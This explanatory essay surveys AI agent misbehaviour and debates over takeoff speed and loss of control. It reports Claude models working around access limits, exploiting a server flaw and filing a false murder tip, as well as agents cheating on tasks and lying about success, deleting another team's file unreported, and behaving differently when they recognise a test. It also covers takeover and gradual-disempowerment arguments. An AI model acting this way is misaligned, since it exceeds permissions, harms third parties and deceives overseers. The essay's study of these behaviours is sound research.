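Developers now measure destructive behaviour before release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, gives a destructive rate of 18–25% for that model in coding work and 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. These rates come from a stress test in which testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, so they don't measure how often the models act destructively in normal use. In monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produce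 a million responses a day would still have 100 such cases daily.

### Visa forms and a murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
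- It submitted sensitive forms that it should not have submitted.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get past limits on its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

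The best-known case occurred on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Haiku filled in the page's form, saying that it might know something about one of the killings.

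The police had not noticed the tip before Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The damage was slight mainly because a spam filter or a person had marked it that way. If the tip had seemed credible, detectives could have spent more than two months on it before learning where it came from.

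Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The case of the shortened web addresses fits this description well. A limit blocked Claude from a page it was trying to reach, and Claude found a route that the limit did not cover, just as the Qwen team's agents did when the team blocked their commands.

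Fortune's account of the fake murder tip mentions no restriction that Haiku had to get around. Someone told it to perform tasks on arbitrary pages of the live internet, and filling in a form is an obvious task on a page that consists of one. Haiku showed poor judgment, since a sensible person would have seen that this form was different. Whoever decided to point it at random websites also showed poor judgment. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, which may be another case of the same mistake.

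The two explanations lead to different remedies. Anthropic has been modifying Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which is a reasonable response to persistence. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access would have prevented the tip regardless of Haiku's judgment.

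### Why nobody can calculate an overall rate

The three searches for unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models show why adding these cases up would reveal very little about how often AI agents misbehave.

| Search | Runs | Cases | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security tests with possible internet access | 141,006 | 3 | 47,000 |
| Anthropic, much wider search | 481 million | 4 | 120 million |
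| UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 5 |

The highest of these rates is about 25 million times the lowest, but all of them are correct. Claude probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million runs. Anthropic's first pass flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access, and the rate among those is higher, at about one in 2.3 million. In the British runs, by contrast, a model skilled at hacking had an open connection and a reason to use it. The searches also counted different things. Anthropic's two looked for break-ins, while the British figure covers any action beyond the exercise that affected real people.

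Rogero cites an analysis in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.01%, because a session may contain hundreds of responses and Transluce looked for different faults and studied different models.

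The published cases are also unrepresentative. Companies decide what to search for, and journalists prefer to cover a murder case rather than one about a shortened web address. They rarely write about an agent that reached a locked page and stopped. Other cases may remain undiscovered, as Anthropic's fourth incident did for seven months. Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure, so the number of published cases may grow even if the agents' behaviour stays the same.

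A single well-documented case can show that a behaviour is possible, as o3's graphics program showed that a model can knowingly disobey. Predicting how often the warehouse agent would do this would require counting both its chances to disobey and the times it did.

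## Does the danger depend on a sudden leap in ability?

None of the AI systems in these incidents could stop people from shutting it down. In the 2000s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that a later system would gain that ability too quickly for anyone to respond. So far, AI has improved over years, in public view and at several companies at once. This gradual progress is good news if the danger depends on a sudden leap, so it helps to know which parts of the argument rely on one.

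### Why the early writers expected a leap

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer. The improved machines would find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) recounts this argument and adds that the pace of the explosion depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes AI better at finding more, but later improvements are harder because researchers tend to make the easiest ones first. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected rapid progress, partly because computers would keep getting better while people searched for the right software, so whoever found it could run many fast copies at once.

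In 2003, Bostrom thought that getting from the AI of that time to human level looked much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence. He thought the last stage might take "days rather than years".

Yudkowsky also argued in his 2008 chapter that a steady cause can have a sudden effect. Natural selection enlarged human brains gradually over millions of years, to about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. He also warned that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by putting a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, when the two are close together on a scale that includes mice. An AI could seem stupid for years and then overtake both within a month or so, although he did not find that exact scenario plausible.

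Language models are hard to place on a single scale of ability. In 2022 they could write fluent essays but failed at most software tasks that take a person more than a minute. For several years they have been better than most people at some things and worse at others.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of further splits each one causes, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. The physicists added layers of uranium and graphite steadily, and the 57th took k past 1. The next day they pulled out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each stage until mid-afternoon, when it kept climbing.

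Self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself triggers 0.9994 more on average. Counting the first improvement, the total is 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667. If each improvement triggers 1.0006 more, the total grows without limit. After 100 rounds the two totals are 97 and 103, so an observer could easily fail to tell which process was under way.

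Growth without a limit can still be slow. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.0006 more in the next round, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. That is about two minutes if a round lasts a tenth of a second, but about 22 years if each round needs a week of experiments.

The value of k can also change. Suppose k starts at 1.5, so the first improvement triggers 1.5 more, but new ones become harder to find and k falls by a fifth each round. By the third round k is below 1, and the total number of improvements never reaches nine. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer would take the pile past the threshold, and he had control rods ready. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, or even say whether one number describes its progress. The comparison shows that gradual work can produce a sudden change, but it gives little reason to think that AI research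 will.

### Hanson's case for gradual growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that a sudden leap was unlikely in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and takes its title from "foom", their word for a very fast rise in ability.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the best ones secret and uses them to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

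The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had a skilled team, and he had understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, years before almost anyone else. Yet his tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

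Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company working in secret would miss most of them. He also said that a leader's advantage over its competitors grows if past wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The advantage shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share technical standards, or if they need one another's products. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread less unequally than some earlier innovations, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

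Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added one he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output improves its ability to produce more. He thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A computer mouse makes a programmer slightly faster without changing the programmer's brain, but an AI that rewrites itself changes the system that does the rewriting. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than scientists do. An AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep its rivals from using them.

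Both men relied on very few cases and chose them knowing how they had turned out. Progress since then has looked more like Hanson's picture. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) tracks METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that leading models can complete with 50% reliability. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025, and about 12 hours by May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which came from a different company. The time horizon grew 1,440-fold in about four years, but no single year accounts for most of that growth, and no company left the others far behind. AI also now does a good deal of the work of improving AI, a recursivity that Engelbart's tools never achieved.

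### Which steps need speed?

The argument for catastrophe has several steps, and a slower takeoff affects them differently.

| Step | Does it need a leap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People state a goal badly | No | A score that leaves out the leaking roof is wrong at any speed |
| Training produces the wrong goal | No | The coin-game agent learned to go right without any leap |
| The system resists shutdown or gathers resources | No | This depends on its goal and its options |
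| One system overpowers everyone | Largely | It must outgrow its rivals before they can catch up or combine against it |
| People get only one chance | Largely | With slower growth, weaker systems fail first, while people can still repair the damage |

One company could gain a large lead without a sudden leap in ability. If two companies start level, and one improves its systems by 10% a month while the other manages 5%, the faster company's systems will be about 16 times as capable after five years. Hanson would reply that the slower company would copy the faster one long before then.

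Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that some people think the danger requires one or more of five kinds of takeoff, perhaps because earlier writing emphasised them:

- A fast takeoff takes little time.
- A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than past trends would have suggested.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one group, or one AI system, far more powerful than anyone else.
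- In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress explosively, at least for a while.
- In recursive self-improvement, one particular system keeps improving itself.

Progress can be fast, discontinuous or concentrated without being all three. The progress from 30 seconds to 12 hours was fast, but not very discontinuous or very concentrated.

Carlsmith's own argument does not depend on any of the five. He argues that people will become able to build systems that plan well and understand how power works, and will have strong incentives to use them. Building such systems with safe goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use. Some will seek power in ways nobody intended, and their combined efforts may permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He calls these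 figures subjective and highly unstable.

This argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, because many systems can each take a little power and no single one has to defeat everyone. Its weak point is that systems with different goals might get in one another's way, as companies and governments do. But Carlsmith notes that the safety of different systems may be correlated even if nobody coordinates them. Copies of one model share its faults, and in Vaid's experiments agents learned cheats from their teammates, so the systems may not balance one another as well as separate companies do.

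Even Yudkowsky did not rely entirely on AI improving quickly. He gave three reasons for assuming large jumps in ability: he thought they were probable, he thought assuming them was cautious, and he thought the assumption discouraged people from building AI they did not understand. If assuming slow improvement were more cautious, he would want a plan that still worked if AI stayed near human level for years.

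The speed of progress does change which remedies are worth having. Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps were possible, so he refused to rely on programmers being able to monitor or correct an AI against its will. The only remedy left was to build an AI that does not want to do harm. Approvals, spending limits and off switches may work for years if progress is gradual, and people can use that time to improve the AI's goals as well.

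### Delegation under competitive pressure

People may also hand over control a little at a time because each step benefits them. Yudkowsky and colleagues touched on this incentive in 2010, when they thought the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They also worried about an arms race that the competitor least concerned with safety might win.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same pressure works between companies. Suppose two warehouse companies each make £4 profit on every £100 of sales, before any spending on approvals. One lets its agent place orders freely. The other pays managers to approve every order, which costs £5 per £100 of sales. If it charges the same prices as its competitor, it loses £1 on every £100, so it soon cuts back on approvals. This can happen even if neither company believes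 that unsupervised agents are safe.

People then stop preparing for the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If young people expect software to run warehouses, fewer train as managers, and companies spend less on teaching them. Ten years later, a company that wants human managers again may not find any. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the end of this process on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they have no other options, and the system they have built could stop them from changing course.

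Carlsmith adds that people find it hard to refuse useful systems. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would seize power if they could, but they would design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them despite the risk.

However, Carlsmith points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulation, lawsuits and the market keep their standards up. A law that required both warehouse companies to pay for approvals would remove the careful company's disadvantage, at least within one country. Customers also avoid products that obviously fail, so he does not expect anyone to knowingly deploy useless systems. He worries more about systems that do well in every test and fail only in circumstances nobody tested.

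Delegating more work to AI agents can increase harm even if no agent becomes more capable. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful. The agents would then take 10 million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. If people take 60 days to discover the problem, there will have been 600 harmful actions by then. Police in Philadelphia learned of Claude's false murder tip after 81 days, and the same delay here would allow 810 harmful actions.

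If the company expands to 100,000 agents, it can keep the number of misdirected parcels at 600 either by cutting the error rate to one in 10 million or by finding problems within six days instead of 60. Six hundred misdirected parcels are a nuisance, and the company can correct every copy of the agent once it finds the fault. The same number of harmful acts becomes dangerous if they build on one another or if some of them cannot be undone.

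### Good scores and worsening outcomes

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways AI could cause harm gradually. One arises because some goals are harder to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. This method can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. AI trained by trial and error will therefore improve faster at persuading Bob than at helping him think.

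Christiano argues that this difference spreads through society over time. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600 of them, and the city rewards an AI system for reducing reports. The system makes reporting more tedious. The next year there are 1,100 burglaries and 400 reports, so the system's score has improved by a third even though the city is less safe.

People would notice this and change the measure, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make the repairs, and they have to judge that AI by measures too. Reformers may eventually face opposition from the systems they want to change, and a state that slows down may fall behind its rivals. There may be no single day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people may really be getting richer in the meantime.

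The same problem can arise when a person does the scoring. Suppose a trainer marks an AI's answers to 100 questions and is mistaken about five of them. An AI that always tells the truth scores 95, but one that says whatever the trainer believes scores 100. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that training can reward deception in this way even if no one intends it to.

Much of this is familiar from human institutions. Police forces have manipulated crime figures, and surveys that ask people directly whether they have been burgled can reveal this. Christiano admits that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. His argument depends on measurement falling further and further behind, and he does not estimate how fast that would happen.

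Christiano's other route starts gradually and ends suddenly. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They perform well in training because that gets them deployed, and they may remain useful for years. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. From then on, influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well. A war or a serious cyberattack could cause a few systems to fail, creating unfamiliar conditions that would make others fail too.

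This route does not require a sudden leap in ability. The sudden change comes from people's dependence on the machines, which can build up gradually without anyone noticing. Christiano thought that fast progress would make matters worse, but he was worried even if the transition took several years.

Christiano also said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Developers change successful systems a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. Hacker-Opus, for example, showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its current task. Societies can also make sure that hospitals, power stations and banks can still run without AI, though Christiano warned that this might be very expensive.

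### Losing influence without any plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require any machine to scheme. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control. A less obvious protection is that businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Even dictatorships have had to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate.

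If AI does the work, this protection weakens in stages. Companies replace workers, so households earn less and their choices matter less to business. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. People might vote to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from AI can spend money to change laws and public opinion. The institutions that might have corrected one another are all under the same pressure.

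Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and people's choices direct 90 of them. AI raises production to 1,000 units, and people direct 150 of them. People are two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 90% to 15%. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might be content with it. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and electricity, so that people struggle to afford basic needs even as the economy booms.

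In this account, the economy and the state drift away from serving human interests even though each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making individual systems obey their designers is not enough. But Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain a problem if AI systems do not seek power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that noticing does not help much if everyone who acts on the problem loses out to others who don't.

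In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out resistance. In the story, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people form movements, strike, pass laws and fight over new technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as something that opens a door, while people decide whether to walk through it.

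This is a good objection to the assumption that change will be smooth, but it doesn't mean all will be well. Jedlička thinks fear of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society before such AI exists. Conflict might slow the spread of AI or push governments to adopt military AI faster.

Real countries also show that a state can need its people's taxes less and still serve them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. No state has yet been able to do without its people's work, so there is no direct historical test of the argument.

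### How fast is AI moving now?

The best evidence of self-reinforcing progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR tracked an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, that ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence.

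If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use this figure in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. That rate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a very fast takeoff. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a good deal. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

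The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo raised to 75% in July. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November forecast relies heavily on one company's data and a guess about what caused the change. The group published it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

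Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

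The two findings are compatible. To make research 1.7 times as fast, AI only has to save about 41% of the time it takes, for example by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. If people always had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could never become more than ten times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. Epoch's result suggests that inventing new methods still required people in October. But it covers only one invention, and it shows what particular models could do rather than how fast models are improving. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that the more optimistic tests mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

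If the AI Futures Project is right, the takeoff could last a year or two. That is much longer than the days Bostrom describes, but still little time for a parliament or a court to act. The delay in finding mistakes would then matter more, because 60 days is about a sixth of a one-year takeoff but less than 1% of a 20-year one.

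## Would the mistakes be noticed and corrected in time?

If AI improves over years, its early failures should be small enough for people to repair. Even a pessimist like Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that, if AI systems were prone to pursuing subgoals destructively, researchers would see "lots of non-catastrophic mistakes in the laboratory" as a warning. Researchers have since seen many mistakes. But a warning only helps if people find the mistake, understand it and fix its cause before more capable systems repeat it on a larger scale.

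### The case for ordinary correction

Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values also differ from one another, and that a future shaped by a slightly misaligned machine may be no worse than one shaped by some other person. Incentives also stop most malicious people from doing anything very bad. A trained system's values therefore don't have to be identical to ours to avoid disaster, but nobody knows how close they need to be.

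Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, suspected that training would get fairly close to human values. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out even one part of those values could ruin the result. Without boredom, for example, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answered that a face without a nose looks badly wrong too, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Children drawing from memory make that kind of mistake, and so do people who try to list human values. One reader replied that it is much harder to test whether a machine has understood values than whether it can draw a face. Mistakes in its values might therefore go uncorrected, because people living in a false utopia might not notice anything wrong, whereas they would easily spot a missing nose.

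Grace also applied the argument for catastrophe to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from human welfare, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. If that is because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, the argument about AI has to include this difference, which is probably important. Employees refuse orders, leak documents and testify in court, but a company run by AI agents might have nobody to do this. Agents sometimes report problems, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, but investigators know of no agent that reported the Hugging Face break-in.

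Grace thought people might also get decades of practice in dealing with AI's attempts to gain power, because AI would do only a tiny share of the world's thinking at first and would come to do most of it only gradually. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely. Expecting decades of practice now looks optimistic, given the forecasts in the previous section.

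The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more fully that mistakes would be corrected in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes this literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will switch it off and redesign it. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, so a system without common sense would fail long before it could do much damage. Similarly, a company whose warehouse agent let the roof leak at one small depot would not put it in charge of the whole network.

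Narayanan and Kapoor propose safeguards that do not depend on the system having good goals. They want companies to audit AI systems, monitor them while they run, give them only the access they need, and make their actions reversible wherever possible. They also want automatic circuit breakers to stop a system that crosses a safety limit. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action, because the person either starts approving everything without thinking or loses out to a less careful competitor. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on loss of control, likewise treats safety as a property of a whole system. By that reasoning, a flawed agent in a well-designed warehouse may do less harm than a better agent in a poorly designed one.

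The two also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements effectively ruled out that impact. However, astronomers could measure the asteroid without making an impact more likely, whereas people can observe a more capable AI system only by building one.

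AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims in this case that speculative risks deserve less priority, that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them, and that advanced AI will spread slowly. The speed of adoption matters most for correcting mistakes, because companies that adopt AI quickly may give it important work before it has had time to fail at less important work.

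### Accidents during testing

The paperclip robot's owners can learn from its failure because the errand is minor. In 2026, several of the most serious known accidents happened during tests, before anyone had come to trust the systems. OpenAI's agents gained internet access on their own, a configuration mistake gave Anthropic's models access, and Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left access open.

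In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

They think their main argument has nevertheless held up. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely even to fairly small harms. In their view, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They do not consider control solved, because more capable agents will need better methods, but they expect extra money spent on control to achieve more than extra money spent on alignment research.

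This reading is reasonable, because the known cases fit gradual progress better than a sudden leap. But we know only about the agents that people caught, so these would look bad at hiding even if others had hidden successfully. Searching old records helps because it can find cases that nobody noticed at the time.

### Behaving well in every tested situation

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, compares AI with more familiar machines. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor list what could go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve, and make sure that none of these failures causes a disaster. A toaster's designer plans for bread, so the toaster may start a fire if someone puts cloth in it. An AI agent that works in thousands of different situations will meet many that its designers never imagined. Its engineers are like someone who says an aeroplane's design is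 very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that developers would have to verify what such a system is trying to do, because they cannot check its behaviour in every situation. The coin game and the poisoned recipes have since shown that real systems can pass the usual tests and then fail when circumstances change. Methods for verifying a system's goals remain unreliable, so developers still depend heavily on behavioural tests.

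Tests can miss rare failures even in familiar situations. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million actions. A developer who tests 100,000 actions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers' agents take 10 million actions a day, the harmful action will happen about 10 times a day. Some failures will therefore appear first in real use, however careful the testers are. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for monitoring AI systems after release, provided the harm is small enough to repair.

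### Is misbehaviour becoming less common?

Some recent results are encouraging. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs leading models through 17 safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's test of reward hacking puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

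Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Weld and Etzioni feared almost exactly this from their softbot in 1994.

OpenAI's result is a big change from earlier in 2026, when METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so we cannot calculate how much of the change is real improvement. The gap between companies suggests that capable models can be built without a high rate of cheating. It also means that a third company's customers may still be exposed to cheating even if two others have made progress.

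Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The warning in the title is plausible, but a model that is honest when little is at stake may still cheat when it has more to gain.

Comparisons between Anthropic's models give a more mixed picture. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated often on two tasks and almost never on the others, averaging about 10%. Opus 5.5 had the next lowest average, about 30%. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice then added a line at the start of the instructions telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

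The table combines these results with two of Anthropic's own measurements. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card* for version 5.1, 2026).

| Measurement | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in Anthropic's coding stress test | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Cheating, average over peralice's tasks | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |
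| Cheating on one of those tasks | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
| Cheating on that task when told it is a test | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |
| Anthropic's audits in which recognising a test affected a choice | Mythos 5.1: 35% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

Misbehaviour fell in every comparison, but the size of the fall depended on whether the model was told it was being tested. Cheating on this task dropped by 87% between the two versions of Fable when testers announced the test, and by 40% when they didn't.

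These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier experiments. The line may have served as a hint about how to behave as well as a notice that someone was watching. But OpenAI's o3 kept planning to cheat when METR asked it not to, so hints do not always help.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also work out that it is in a test without being told. Anthropic looks for this in its audits, which are automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do.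 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more.

This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves 43% of the time when nobody is testing it. Audits are artificial, so the model is often right when it concludes that it is in one, and the judge may be wrong about what affected a choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising an audit changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, the audits understate the danger. If it led the model to treat harmful actions as harmless fiction, the audits may overstate it.

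AI models have behaved both better and worse when they took a situation to be a test or simulation. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive far less often when it said it was in a test. In 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were part of a simulation. A model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks a situation is real would be safer, and in its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to act as if the consequences may be real.

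A good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that this may happen more often than the company believes. It also acknowledges that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Even so, the company considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting its behaviour in general.

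### Repairs that hide the fault

When developers find bad behaviour, they usually train the model against it. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines companies doing this each time they catch their AI systems faking data or stealing money. The number of known incidents falls year after year, and a manager predicts from the trend that a large enough model will never cause one. But the training may have taught the systems only to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he was good at hiding his drug use.

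Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks. Its developer catches 80 of these cases and trains the model until no detected cases remain. The developer can't tell from that result whether the training made the model honest on all 80 tasks, which would leave 20 cases of cheating, or made it honest on 40 and better at hiding its cheating on the other 40, which would leave 60.

An automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had lied about which numbers its code used, and the difference, though slight, mattered. On another programming task with known flaws, the model did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test measured. As far as peralice could tell, Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates its success and exploits weak grading about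 as much as Opus 5.5 does, and the large improvement is limited to one recognisable kind of cheating.

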